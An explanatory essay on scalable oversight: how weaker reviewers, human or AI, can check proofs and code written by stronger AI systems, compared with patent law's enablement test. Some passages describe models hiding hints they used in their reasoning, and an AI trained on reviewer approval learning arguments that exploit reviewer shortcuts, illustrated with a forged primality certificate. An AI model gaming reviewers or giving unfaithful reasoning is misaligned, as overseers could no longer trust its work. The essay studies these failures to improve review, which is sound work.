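# What standard should decide whether AI reasoning can be checked by weaker reviewers

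## What does it mean for a weaker reviewer to check stronger work?

AI systems now write proofs, computer code and research reports that the people who receive them could not have written. A reviewer, who may be a person or a smaller AI model standing in for one, still has to decide whether to accept the work. The difference in ability between the author and the reviewer is the capability gap. A weaker reviewer cannot check the work by redoing it, so what they can check depends a good deal on what the author provides along with the answer.

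For example, anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 = 83 × 97. Finding the two factors takes longer, because a person who tries the primes in order (2, 3, 5, 7 and so on) reaches 83 on the twenty-third attempt. The claim that 8,053 is prime, meaning that no whole number except 1 and itself divides it, can't be confirmed with a single multiplication. A reviewer who knows only school arithmetic has to try all 24 primes up to 89, which repeats the work of establishing the claim.

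Readers who know more can use a shorter method. In 1975 the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a compact certificate. For 8,053 it consists of the number 2 and the factorisation 8,052 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 11 × 61. The checker raises 2 to the power 8,052, divides by 8,053 and confirms that the remainder is 1. They then repeat this with the powers 8,052/2, 8,052/3, 8,052/11 and 8,052/61, confirm that none of those remainders is 1, and check that 2, 3, 11 and 61 are prime. For a number this small, the certificate takes more work than trial division. For a number hundreds of digits long, trial division would not finish in any practical amount of time, but the certificate would still be short. However, a checker who doesn't know the theorem behind the certificate can't tell from this arithmetic whether 8,053 is prime.

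### Why AI makes the problem pressing

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems (DeMillo and Lipton 2026, *The Industrialization of Noise*). Four days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) reported that 42% of the results came with a complete proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. People have to check the results that have no Lean proof, which is slow. The mathematician Henry Wilton expected to need months to go through the dozen or more results that mattered most to him (quoted in Proofs and Prompts 2026, *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions*). New results have continued to appear, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November by an Anthropic employee working with Claude models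 (Binder 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

A reviewer can be too weak for the work by lacking either the ability or the time to check it. In software, the amount of work is as much a problem as its difficulty. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did in 2021–2025. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight well before experts become unable to understand that output.

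Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight, and Bodkin and colleagues cite two standard definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making good use of limited human oversight when training AI models, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. Many proposed methods rest on the hope that judging an answer is easier than producing one. This is clearly true of factoring 8,051, since a reader can check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97. It is true of proving that 8,053 is prime only once someone has found the right kind of certificate and a reader who can use it.

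Much of the vocabulary comes from the theory of proof systems, where a prover supplies an argument and a verifier accepts or rejects it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, used a large language model as the prover and a smaller one as the verifier, and measured the capability gap by the computing power used to train each. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, by Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), the verifier is a person who has limited attention and tends to make mistakes.

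### Reproducing, judging and understanding

"Checking" covers at least three abilities that a reviewer might gain from a piece of work: reproducing it, judging correctly whether it is right, and understanding why it is right. A good textbook proof gives a good student all three, which is perhaps why people seldom separate them.

As with factoring, a reviewer can check an answer without being able to produce it, and this holds for much harder problems. The research organisation Epoch AI built its *FrontierMath* collection of open problems from questions that had no known solution but for which a program can test any proposed one. One asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of plus and minus ones in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Testing a candidate means comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which a computer can do easily. Contributors guessed that, depending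 on the problem, the best-placed mathematician would need between a week and ten years of full-time work to have an even chance of success. Outsiders are in a similar position with OpenAI's October release. They can run the Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with the prompts that produced them.

A reviewer can also judge work without understanding it. The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he was fairly sure it was a proof because it had a Lean certificate, and that hardly any human had yet understood any of the new proofs. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years, found the paper "impossible to read" without AI help.

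A reviewer can reproduce a result without judging whether it is right, and a faulty method followed faithfully gives the same fault every time. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small language models from successive points in their written reasoning to see which answers they reached. For one model in its long-reasoning mode, about one in eight wrong answers was stable from the first step onward, meaning that fresh attempts reached the same wrong answer more often than not. A reviewer who reran the model in those cases and treated agreement as confirmation would often have accepted the wrong answer.

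A person can understand why a claim is true without leaving anything that others could check. The claim does have to be true, since nobody can understand why a false claim is right. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis describes a theorem whose proof felt so obvious that he never wrote it down. The audience at his last invited talk got the theorem as an informal remark at the foot of a slide, so they had no proof to judge.

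People disagree about whether correctness or understanding matters more. Kirchner and colleagues hold that correctness matters more when the stakes are high. Bodkin and colleagues, writing about code inside AI companies, call approval without comprehension meaningless. DeMillo and Lipton go further and doubt that the two can be separated at all. In their view, a theorem comes to count as true only after people have read it, criticised it and absorbed it into their own work. The Unique Games proof is evidence against this as an account of how people come to believe a theorem, since Aaronson had good grounds for confidence before anyone had absorbed the proof. Their view is more plausible as an account of what mathematicians want from a proof. Much of the disagreement seems to be about the purpose of review. An engineer who needs one number from a calculation can use it without understanding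 the idea behind it, but a team that must modify a program next month probably needs to understand how it works.

Patent law requires an "enabling" disclosure, one that lets a skilled reader reproduce the invention, while the technical standards from computer science mostly concern whether a reader can judge the work. Neither kind of standard guarantees that the reader will understand the work, though they may gain some understanding in the process.

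### A checkable argument and a faithful explanation

When a language model works on a hard problem, it usually writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before its final answer. The chain of thought may not be an accurate record of how the model reached the answer, but it reads like one, and reviewers may be inclined to treat it that way.

The evidence is against trusting a model's written reasoning without further checks. In experiments that Du and colleagues review, researchers put a hint in the question, and models often gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint in their reasoning. Du and colleagues also measured how much each written step changed the model's chance of reaching its final answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first of these steps didn't change the chance, but the second, which uncovered a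 sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52% to about 94%. The two steps look alike, and AI judges did poorly at telling from the text which steps had mattered, especially when the answer was correct.

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether an explanation describes how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model says that 8,051 = 83 × 97 and adds that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The model may have found the factors this way, or it may have recalled them from its training data and added the algebra afterward. In either case, a reviewer can confirm both the multiplication and the algebra. An argument is checkable if a reviewer can use it to establish whether the claim is true, and an explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the answer. Zhang and colleagues call checkability without faithfulness "verifiability without transparency".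 An explanation can also be faithful without being checkable, since "I guessed" may be an accurate account of how the model got its answer but gives a reviewer no support for it.

Checkability and faithfulness do tend to occur together. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) describes training aimed at faithfulness that also made the reasoning easier to follow, as graded by another model. Still, a reviewer has to know which one they need, because deciding whether to accept a proof requires a checkable argument, while deciding whether to trust the model with the next task, or whether it is concealing something, may well require a faithful explanation.

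Researchers use the word "legibility" in a weak and a strong sense. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses the weak sense, in which a chain of thought is legible if a person can follow it, even when the reasoning is confused or wrong. Whether it contains all the necessary steps is a separate score, called coverage. Kirchner and colleagues use the strong sense, in which reasoning is legible when it is clear and easy to check, so that a given reviewer would spot the errors. Review needs the strong sense because a reviewer can follow reasoning easily and still be fooled by it.

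### Completeness and soundness

Kirchner and colleagues define the strong sense precisely using two properties from the theory of proof systems. Completeness means that the verifier accepts correct work when the prover argues for it properly. Soundness means that the verifier rejects incorrect work, however the prover argues for it. A reviewer needs both, because a reviewer could be perfectly sound by rejecting everything, or perfectly complete by accepting everything, without checking the work.

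Neither people nor language models manage either property perfectly outside formal settings, so in practice researchers work with two error rates: how often a reviewer rejects good work and how often the reviewer accepts bad work. The second rate is harder to measure because it depends on how the bad work is chosen. A reviewer who catches nearly all honest mistakes may catch very few errors that someone picked because reviewers miss them.

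### Five matters for any standard

Saying that a reviewer "can check" a piece of work leaves a lot open. Anyone proposing a standard has to settle five matters.

1. Who the reviewer is. Pratt's certificate serves a reader who knows some number theory and is useless to one who doesn't. The candidates include a specialist, a layperson in a hurry, a smaller model and a proof-checking program. There is also the question of what help the reviewer gets. Moshkovitz could make headway with the Unique Games paper by putting questions to an AI model, so "a complexity theorist" and "a complexity theorist with an AI model" are different reviewers.

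2. What the reviewer must be able to do, whether that is to reproduce, to judge or to understand. A Lean proof may fully satisfy a reader who wants a verdict and leave one who wants the idea with nothing. Bodkin and colleagues ask for understanding outright: they propose that the people responsible for a piece of AI research explain it to auditors, without AI assistance, before development continues.

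3. How much effort the standard allows. Twenty-four divisions are a fair thing to ask of a reader. But trial division would also settle a number of three hundred digits, given unlimited time, so a standard that sets no limit on effort hardly rules anything out. The limit has to take account of everything else waiting for review, too. Months of work might be reasonable for one major theorem and out of the question for 372 results at once, which is why DeMillo and Lipton treat human attention as the scarce resource.

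4. How much of the claim the check must cover. Take an example in the manner of Zhang and colleagues, a conference schedule that has to meet 200 requirements and breaks one of them. An organiser who checks a single requirement at random has one chance in 200 of finding the fault. A check can also be thorough and still fall short of the claim, as when it establishes a special case of a general theorem. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had solved only special cases for 27% of the problems in its release.

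5. Whether the standard holds when the author tries to mislead. Suppose a checker of prime certificates gets into the habit of skipping the last step, where they make sure that the factors are themselves prime. Somebody now submits 85, with the number 4 and the factorisation 84 = 6 × 14. The remainders come out as they should: 1 for the power 84, and 16 for both 84/6 and 84/14. The checker accepts 85 as prime, though it is 5 × 17. With honest and careful authors the shortcut might never have done any harm, and a long record of correct verdicts would have hidden the weakness. An AI author need not intend any deception to find such a gap. If its training rewards whatever the reviewer accepts, then arguments that exploit the reviewer's habits earn the same reward as sound ones.

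## What does patent law demand of an enabling disclosure?

American patent examiners and judges regularly have to accept or reject descriptions of inventions that they could not have made. The standard they use, which Congress and the courts have developed over more than two centuries, starts from a bargain. The government gives an inventor a temporary monopoly, which normally ends twenty years after the application, and in return the inventor publishes instructions that anyone may use after that. Congress has required such instructions since the Patent Act of 1790, according to *Amgen v. Sanofi*, a Congressional Research Service briefing on the most important recent case.

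The rule is now in section 112(a) of Title 35 of the US Code. A patent has two main parts: a specification, which describes the invention, and numbered claims, which define what others may not make, use or sell without permission. Section 112(a) requires the specification to explain how to make and use the invention "in such full, clear, concise, and exact terms as to enable" a skilled person to do both. (*In re Brana* (1995), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases, quotes this wording.) A specification that meets this requirement is an enabling disclosure.

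*The Enablement Requirement*, a chapter of the examiners' manual of the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), explains how to apply the rule. The inventor doesn't have to describe a finished commercial product. In a case about cleaning semiconductor wafers, it was enough that the inventors had shown how their system improved the process. But the instructions have to match the claims, and most enablement litigation is about claims that go further than the instructions.

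### The skilled person and the filing date

The skilled person is an imagined practitioner with ordinary skill in the field. When an invention combines two fields, the standard uses one such practitioner from each. In a 1973 case about electronically controlled fuel injection, the Patent Office's appeal board asked whether a computer specialist and a fuel-injection specialist could build the system together.

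Because the skilled person is imaginary, applicants often submit statements from real people who say they could follow the instructions. The USPTO warns examiners that such a witness may have more than ordinary skill, and so need less experimentation than the skilled person would, or may have had help that isn't in the document. The programmer in *In re Brown* had written a working program for the invention, but only after several meetings with the inventor. The court gave the programmer's statement little weight because the inventor might have passed on vital information in those meetings.

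An inventor may leave out what skilled people already know, and the USPTO prefers that they do. How much they can leave out depends on the field. In mechanical and electrical engineering, one example may be enough for a broad claim, because a skilled person can usually predict what a change will do. Chemistry and biology are less predictable, so inventors have to explain more. One applicant described a vaccine against a single bird virus, claimed vaccines against all RNA viruses, a very broad group, and lost. The examiner had pointed out that five years after the application, researchers still had no vaccine against HIV, which is also an RNA virus.

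A reader cannot find one particular microorganism in the soil from a written description, so courts let inventors deposit a sample in a public collection instead.

A disclosure must be enabling on the day the inventor files it. The USPTO notes that a disclosure which would have failed in January 1990 might have passed in January 1996, because the field had advanced. Later publications can't supply what the original left out. An applicant may submit later experiments to show that the invention works, but the examiner must check that the experimenters used only the original instructions and what skilled people knew on the filing date. Without this rule, someone could patent a guess and wait for others to work out how to make it succeed.

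### Reasonable and undue experimentation

Few inventions work on the first attempt from written instructions. The Supreme Court considered how much experimentation a patent may require in *Minerals Separation v. Hyde* (1916), a case about concentrating metal ores by agitating them with oil and water. Ores differ, so anyone using the process had to run preliminary tests to find the right treatment for each one. The Court accepted this, reasoning that the law requires no more certainty than is reasonable for the subject. Since then, the question has been whether the experimentation required of a skilled person is reasonable or undue.

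Courts have not set a fixed limit on how much time or money the experimentation may take. In one case, studies costing about $50,000 and taking six to twelve months did not by themselves make the experimentation undue. In software, one court accepted four hours for a skilled programmer to write a program, while another called one to two years of programmers' work clearly unreasonable. The guidance available to the reader matters as much as the time. A long series of tests may be acceptable if the work is routine or the inventor has explained how to proceed. In *In re Colianni*, the court upheld the rejection of a claim to mending broken bones with "sufficient" ultrasonic energy because the applicant didn't explain how much was sufficient or how to find out.

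To decide whether experimentation is undue, examiners and courts weigh eight considerations, known as the Wands factors:

- the breadth of the claims
- the nature of the invention
- the state of existing knowledge (the "prior art")
- the level of ordinary skill in the field
- how predictable the field is
- how much direction the inventor gives
- whether there are working examples
- how much experimentation a reader would need to do

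An examiner may not reject a patent on one factor while ignoring the others. But the factors have no set weights, and two careful people can apply them to the same facts and disagree, as happened in In re Wands, the case they are named after.

### How two success rates came out of the same data

The Federal Circuit's *In re Wands* (1988) concerned a test for hepatitis B. Jack Wands and two co-inventors used antibodies, which are proteins that bind to a particular target, to detect a protein from the surface of the virus. Their claims covered tests using any monoclonal antibody (one produced by a line of identical cells) that belonged to the IgM class and bound to the viral protein with at least a stated strength.

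Laboratories made such antibodies by a known procedure. They injected mice with the viral protein, took antibody-producing cells from the spleen and fused them with tumour cells, which can divide indefinitely. They then grew each fused cell into a separate line and tested the antibodies each line produced. Because most lines were of no use, much of the work was screening.

Before filing, the inventors attempted ten fusions, and the first four failed. The next six produced 143 cell lines whose antibodies bound well to the viral protein. The inventors chose nine of these for further analysis and froze the other 134. Four of the nine met every requirement of the claims. Three others belonged to the wrong class. The last two belonged to the right class, but the inventors hadn't measured how strongly they bound.

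The Patent Office's appeal board divided the four successes by all 143 lines, got a success rate of 2.8%, and concluded that a reader would need undue experimentation. Wands divided them by only the nine lines the inventors had analysed and got 44%.

The Federal Circuit agreed with Wands that an untested cell line was not a failure. Counting untested lines as failures would make an inventor's results look less predictable with every extra line they made and saved, which the judges called absurd. Had Wands thrown the frozen lines away, the board's own method would have given a success rate of 44%. The judges added that even a rate of 2.8% would not have decided the case, because people in this field expected to screen many lines to find a good one. They treated the whole attempt, from injecting the mice to testing the antibodies, as a single experiment. The inventors had completed that experiment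 three times and found at least one suitable antibody each time. The court held that the disclosure was enabling, given these results, the well-known methods, the high level of skill in the field, and the specification's detailed guidance and working examples.

Judge Pauline Newman disagreed in part. Wands had argued that he was very unlikely to have picked the only four good lines by luck. If he chose the nine at random, the chance of including all four would be about 1 in 130,000, but nobody had established that the choice was random. Newman also thought that Wands was proving the wrong point. He was claiming every antibody of this kind, so he needed evidence that the results would hold across the whole class, and four examples were too few.

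The majority mainly asked whether a reader who followed the instructions would end up with an antibody that worked, while Newman asked whether the inventors had taught enough to deserve a claim to the whole class. The majority's question seems natural for somebody who wants to run a hepatitis test. Newman's is better for deciding how far a claim may reach, and the Supreme Court later gave it much more prominence.

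### Claiming more means enabling more

*Amgen v. Sanofi*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2023, also concerned antibodies. Amgen's antibodies bind to a protein called PCSK9 and stop it from attaching to a receptor that helps clear cholesterol from the blood. According to the USPTO manual, Amgen had described the structure of 26 antibodies by giving their amino acid sequences, but it claimed every antibody that binds to certain places on PCSK9 and blocks that attachment. This is a functional claim because it defines the class by what its members do, not by their structure.

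The Federal Circuit had heard evidence that the class included millions of antibodies, and that a reader would have to screen each candidate to learn whether it belonged. The Supreme Court agreed that the patents were invalid. It explained that an inventor who claims more must enable more. An inventor who claims a whole class must enable a skilled person to make and use all of it, but doesn't have to describe every member.

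The Court did accept that a few examples may be enough to support a broad claim if the inventor also discloses a "general quality" that runs through the class and makes its members fit for the purpose. The phrase comes from an 1895 dispute over electric lamps. Two inventors had succeeded with a filament of carbonised paper and then claimed filaments made from any fibrous or textile material. Most such materials did not work, and Thomas Edison found a suitable bamboo only after long experimentation. The two inventors had not identified what the working materials had in common.

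An engineer might invent a seal for oil pumps and test it in three kinds of rubber. If the engineer reports only that all three worked, a reader who wants to use a fourth has to test it. If the engineer also explains that any rubber will work as long as it stays elastic at 120°C and absorbs almost no oil, the reader can pick others from a supplier's catalogue. Similarly, an AI system might show that its program gives the right output on 26 inputs, or it might provide an argument that covers every input. Only the argument would support a claim that the program always works.

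Open-ended claims raise the same difficulty. In *MagSil v. Hitachi*, the patent covered magnetic devices whose electrical resistance changed by "at least 10%" at room temperature. That range included changes of several hundred per cent, which researchers did not achieve until nearly twelve years later. The Federal Circuit held the claim invalid because the inventors had not taught anyone how to reach the higher values.

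The argument for letting inventors claim more than they have tested is a serious one. In *In re Goffe* (1976), the court warned that if the first inventor could claim only what they had already found to work, inventors would have little incentive to disclose anything. A competitor could read the patent, change a detail and sell the result. The general-quality rule is a reasonable compromise when the inventor has found a quality that the members of a class share. For antibodies, the rule may give very little protection, because biologists often can't predict from an antibody's sequence whether it will work.

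### Working examples and prophetic examples

US law allows both working examples, which report what the inventor did, and prophetic examples, which describe what the inventor expects to work but has not done. It also allows a patent with no examples if the rest of the description is good enough. In one case that the USPTO cites, the applicant described a light amplifier that nobody had built when he filed. The court held that this alone was no reason to reject the application.

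A reader needs to know whether an example reports completed work or predicts a result. The USPTO asks applicants to write prophetic examples in the present or future tense and to use the past tense only for work they have done. In one case, an inventor admitted using the past tense to describe experiments he had never performed. Deliberately misleading the USPTO can make the whole patent unenforceable.

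A lack of working examples counts against an applicant, especially in an unpredictable field, but an examiner cannot reject an application for that reason alone. One working example is enough to show that the inventor has enabled something, though perhaps much less than the claims cover. An experiment on animals or cells in a dish can serve as a working example of a medical treatment if people in the field accept that such results correlate with results in patients.

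### Who has to prove what

The examiner first assumes the specification is accurate. To reject it, they must explain, with reasons, why a skilled person could not make or use what the inventor claims. The applicant must then answer with evidence or argument that would convince a skilled person, and the examiner decides which side is more likely to be right without repeating the experiments.

Once the Patent Office has granted a patent, a challenger in court has the harder task of proving by "clear and convincing" evidence that the disclosure was inadequate. Most challengers are competitors whom the patent owner has sued. They have a strong reason to look for faults, and often the money to hire experts who can find them.

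### Describing an invention and enabling it

Section 112(a) also has a separate "written description" requirement. Law360's *Fed. Circ. In July Meeting The Enablement Requirement* (2026) explains that the written description must show that the inventors possessed the idea of what they claim, while enablement requires giving other people enough detail to use it.

Suppose a chemist describes a large family of compounds and a reliable way of making any of them. A competitor later succeeds with one member that the chemist never mentioned, and the chemist tries to add a claim to that compound by name. A skilled person could have made it from the original instructions, so the disclosure enables it. But nothing in the application shows that the chemist had this compound in mind, so the claim may fail for lack of written description. A disclosure can also satisfy the written description requirement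 but fail enablement, as when an inventor precisely describes a machine that nobody can build.

Enablement is more useful than written description to someone reviewing AI work. Written description mostly establishes what the inventor had come up with by the filing date, which matters more for deciding who owns an idea than for judging whether the work is any good.

### How courts apply the test after *Amgen*

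The Wands factors still apply after *Amgen*, though some patent lawyers wondered whether that decision had replaced them with something stricter. Later in 2023, the Federal Circuit said in *Baxalta v. Genentech* that *Amgen* had not disturbed the earlier cases, including *Wands*. The court also saw no meaningful difference between "undue" and "unreasonable" experimentation. The patent in *Baxalta* also claimed antibodies by function, and the court found the facts indistinguishable from those in *Amgen* and held the claims invalid. In January 2024, the Patent Office instructed its examiners to keep using the Wands factors for every technology.

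Two decisions from 2026 show how much enablement now depends on exactly what the inventor claims. In April, the Federal Circuit upheld Teva's patents on treating headaches with a class of antibodies that block a protein called CGRP. According to *Patentee Secures Reversal of JMOL on Written Description and Enablement* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Akin Gump, the court relied on prior-art evidence that skilled people already knew this class of antibodies well. Teva was claiming a use for the antibodies, so a reader did not have to discover them first. In June, Eli Lilly, which had lost a $177 million verdict, asked the full court to review the ruling. As Atkins (2026) reports in *Eli Lilly Urges Full Fed. Circ. To Scrap Teva's $177M IP Win*, the company argued that the ruling conflicts with *Amgen* and opens "a truck-sized hole" in the law.

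In July, the Federal Circuit decided *Wyeth LLC v. AstraZeneca Pharmaceuticals LP* (2026), which the National Law Review's report on the ruling (2026) calls the mirror image of the Teva case. Wyeth's patents covered a treatment for lung cancers that resist two older drugs, gefitinib and erlotinib. Both drugs attach to a protein called EGFR, which drives the cancer's growth, but they can detach. Wyeth claimed treatment with compounds that attach permanently at a particular point. A jury found that AstraZeneca had infringed the patents by selling its drug Tagrisso, and awarded Wyeth $107.5 million. The trial judge set the verdict aside, ruling that no reasonable jury could have found the disclosure enabling, and the Federal Circuit agreed.

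The claims required doctors to give a patient a daily "unit dosage", which the specification defined as an amount calculated to produce the desired therapeutic effect. The inventors had tested three compounds on cancer cells in the laboratory, but they gave no example of a dose for a patient and did not explain how to derive one from the laboratory results. The specification stated that a skilled person would know the effective dose for each patient.

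It did contain some dose ranges. One ran from about 0.5 to 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 35 milligrams to 70 grams a day for a 70-kilogram patient. Another put the total daily dose at about 1 to 1,000 milligrams. The inventors had not explained where these figures came from or how to choose a dose within them for a particular compound. AstraZeneca presented evidence, which Wyeth did not rebut, that for two of the three compounds every effective dose in the ranges was more than patients could tolerate. One of the inventors testified that the concentrations in the patents were five times higher than anything doctors could give to patients.

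Wyeth argued that working out a dose was routine. The Federal Circuit replied that an inventor may rely on the reader's knowledge to supplement a disclosure but not to replace a critical part of it. The judges said they were not demanding proof of safety, which is the drug regulator's job, and accepted that inventors often claim treatments with a range of doses and no clinical data. But Wyeth's claims depended on a dose that would have an effect in patients, and the specification left readers to find that dose themselves.

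The missing method seems to have decided the case, though the judges also mentioned the lack of patient examples and the toxic doses. A patent doesn't have to include examples, and a claim can survive even if some of what it covers doesn't work, as long as a skilled person can tell what works from what doesn't without undue effort. Readers of Wyeth's patent could do so only by trial and error.

### The European version

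European law calls the requirement "sufficiency of disclosure". Under Article 83 of the European Patent Convention, an application must disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out. The European Patent Office allows a reasonable amount of trial and error but not an "undue burden", and the skilled person must be able to obtain what the inventor claims across the whole range. In *Regeneron v. Kymab* (2020), the UK Supreme Court applied much the same principle to genetically modified mice and reached a result like the one in *Amgen*. Europe has no separate written description requirement, but its rules that the description must support the claims and that applicants can't add new matter later serve part of the same purpose. European law can be stricter about evidence when a claim depends on a medical effect. If skilled people would not find the effect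 credible without data, the original application must include the data, and later results can't make up for missing data.

### Enablement and the five matters

The law defines its reviewer unusually clearly, as a skilled person of ordinary ability who knows the field as it stood on the filing date and gets no private help from the inventor. This makes the test hard to satisfy by finding one brilliant reader. But the skilled person is hypothetical, so examiners, judges and juries have to imagine how well that person would manage with the disclosure. Patent law is only beginning to consider whether the skilled person should now have an AI model to help.

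The disclosure must enable a skilled person to reproduce the invention, meaning to make and use it, but they don't have to understand it. US courts have long held that even the inventor need not know why an invention works.

Patent law limits how much effort a disclosure may require of its reader, but it doesn't set that limit as a number. A flexible limit makes sense when one test covers both pumps and vaccines, but it makes outcomes hard to predict. Wyeth, for example, won before a jury and then lost before two courts on the same evidence. Courts also apply the test to one patent at a time, so it makes no allowance for a reader who has hundreds of other documents to get through.

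The enablement test is strongest, and most useful to someone reviewing AI work, in its requirement that inventors enable everything they claim. A few good examples won't support a general claim unless something connects them to the other cases. An author who can't show that connection can still be honest by claiming less.

The enablement test is weakest when the author tries to mislead. Examiners presume that what the inventor wrote is true, and they rely on penalties and hostile competitors to expose what isn't. That may work well enough for patents worth $100 million. An AI system that produces hundreds of proofs a day faces no comparable penalty, and most of its results will never have a rival with a reason to challenge them. Even without deception, a reader may follow an enabling disclosure to the end and still not know whether the result is right.

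## Why can a disclosure be enabling and still not be checkable?

Patent offices and courts have applied the enablement test to inventions that use AI, but no court or legal scholar seems to have applied it to arguments that an AI system writes. Using it to decide whether a weaker reviewer can check those arguments would therefore be new.

If a description of a new cipher (a method of scrambling messages) lets a competent programmer build it, scramble a message and recover it with the key, the description is enabling on any ordinary reading. But the programmer still doesn't know whether an eavesdropper could read the message without the key, which matters most to anyone choosing a cipher. Finding out would take an argument covering every kind of attack, or at least a record of skilled people trying to break the cipher and failing, and instructions for building the cipher need not include either.

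### Recipes that nobody can explain

Seymore (2019), in *Patenting the Unexplained*, imagines a researcher who discovers that penicillin cures stomach ulcers. The researcher can state an effective dose and has data from patients, but doesn't know why the treatment works and can't name any bacterium that it kills. This would be enough for an enabling disclosure but might not convince scientists. The first actual report of penicillin curing ulcers appeared in 1951. Most researchers then believed that acid kept the stomach free of bacteria and that stress or diet caused ulcers, and they rejected the finding.

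The rule that an inventor need not know why an invention works goes back at least to an 1887 Supreme Court case about wells. In *Newman v. Quigg* (1989), the Federal Circuit added that any explanation the inventor does give need not be correct. A patent can therefore be valid when its instructions work but its theory is mistaken. A mathematical proof offers only its reasoning, so if one step is false, the proof gives no reason to believe the theorem, even though the theorem may still be true.

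The ulcer story is a fairly good argument for the patent rule. Reviewers could have judged the treatment by its effect on patients, but they insisted on an explanation that fitted their existing beliefs and rejected a treatment that worked. Still, they could not have learned from the patients alone where the treatment stops working. Doctors now know that one bacterium causes many ulcers and that aspirin and similar painkillers cause many others, which no antibiotic will cure. A reader of the imagined patent could not tell the two groups apart or predict whether a different antibiotic would work as well.

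Seymore complains that such a patent gives the public little more than a "cookbook recipe". Researchers who want to know why it works have to run their own experiments, and they may need the patent owner's permission because US law generally makes no exception for such experiments. In an earlier article, *The Teaching Function of Patents* (2010), Seymore proposed disclosure rules that would let patents compete with other technical literature as a source of information. The 2019 proposal is milder. The present minimum would still be enough for a patent, but inventors could get broader claims in return for explaining how and why the invention works. The explanation would give readers a reason to expect untested versions to behave like the tested ones.

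### Making the thing as a test

One defence of the patent standard is that building an invention tests it. *Newman v. Quigg* concerned a machine that supposedly put out more energy than it took in. A judge ordered the inventor to hand it over to the National Bureau of Standards, whose engineers measured the output and found it was smaller than the input. They didn't have to find the mistake in the inventor's theory. This is a great advantage for a reviewer who knows less than the author, because a measurement can refute a claim even if the reviewer would have lost an argument about it.

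Trying out what a disclosure describes helps a reviewer only if the fault shows up in use. A payroll program that mishandles leap days may run without trouble until 29 February 2028. An insecure cipher can encrypt and decrypt messages correctly for years while an eavesdropper reads them. A proof may give the reviewer nothing to run. A reader can copy out each line and reach the author's conclusion even if the fourth line is wrong.

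Patent law has a rule against claims to the impossible, and it has become stricter. The legal blog IP/DE (2024) describes a case in which Satius sued Samsung over a device "for transmitting electric or electromagnetic signals over air". Samsung's expert explained that any signal travelling through air has both an electric and a magnetic part, so a purely electric one cannot travel that way. Satius never directly disputed this, but argued that a reader could still build the device with electromagnetic signals. The trial judge refused to rewrite the claim and held it invalid as indefinite, a defect that normally means skilled readers can't be reasonably certain what a claim covers.

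On 1 October 2026, the Federal Circuit held that a claim whose own words include something impossible is definite but not enabled, and that the whole claim fails (Hooper, *After Satius, Patent Owners Should Audit Their Claims for the Impossible*, 2026). A claim that merely happens to cover a few things that don't work can survive, but the wording of Satius's claim included something impossible.

An earlier case about light-emitting diodes ended similarly. Boston University's claim covered six arrangements of layers, one of which required growing a single-crystal film directly on an amorphous layer, whose atoms have no regular order. According to the law firm Harness IP, the defendants' expert testified that this was impossible, and the university's expert agreed. The university lost, although it argued that readers could make the other five.

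If nobody can enable the impossible, then every enabling disclosure describes something that works. This resembles soundness, the property that a verifier rejects incorrect work, but a court can't tell whether a disclosure is enabling until it has found out, usually from experts, whether the invention works. Similarly, a rule that AI systems must write "enabling" proofs would exclude every false theorem, since no proof can enable a reader to establish something false, but the reviewer would still have to work out whether a given proof is enabling.

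### Who looks for the fault

Patent examiners don't repeat experiments, and the USPTO tells them never to reject an application solely because it lacks evidence that the invention works. Under *Prior Art; General Level of Operability Required*, a section of the USPTO's manual for examiners, when an examiner cites an older document as having already described the invention, the Patent Office presumes that what the document describes works unless the applicant shows otherwise. A mistaken description can therefore enter the technical literature and count against later inventors before anyone has tried to follow it.

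This presumption may be sensible for a patent office. Few people want to build a machine that doesn't work, so a monopoly on one does the public little harm. The presumption is much harder to defend for someone reviewing AI research, because accepting a false theorem or a faulty safety analysis can do a lot of harm once other people rely on it.

Patent law leaves much of the search for faults to litigation. The flaw in Satius's claim was plain from its wording, but the Patent Office granted the patent anyway. Samsung, which had money at stake, found the flaw. IP/DE also admired Samsung's framing. Its lawyers asked the judge to decide whether an electric signal can travel through air, which a judge with no training in physics could settle from the expert's largely unanswered testimony. Arguing that the phrase "electric or electromagnetic" was confusing would have led to a long dispute about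 how engineers use words.

Court cases can also draw out facts that the author would rather not volunteer. In *Wyeth v. AstraZeneca*, Wyeth's own experts gave some of the testimony that the lung-cancer doses were too high for patients (Alston & Bird, *Patent Case Summaries July 15, 2026*, 2026). Witnesses answer under oath, and courts can order a company to hand over its laboratory records. An AI developer could offer something comparable by keeping full logs of what its system tried, including failed attempts.

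An opponent helps most when they are about as skilled as the author. Samsung's expert presumably knew as much about radio as anyone at Satius, but the human critics of an AI-written proof may know far less than the system that wrote it. A second AI system could be the opponent, but then the reviewer has to judge a dispute between two parties who understand the subject better than the reviewer does. Patent courts handle such disputes with expert witnesses, which is expensive and has to be done separately for each case.

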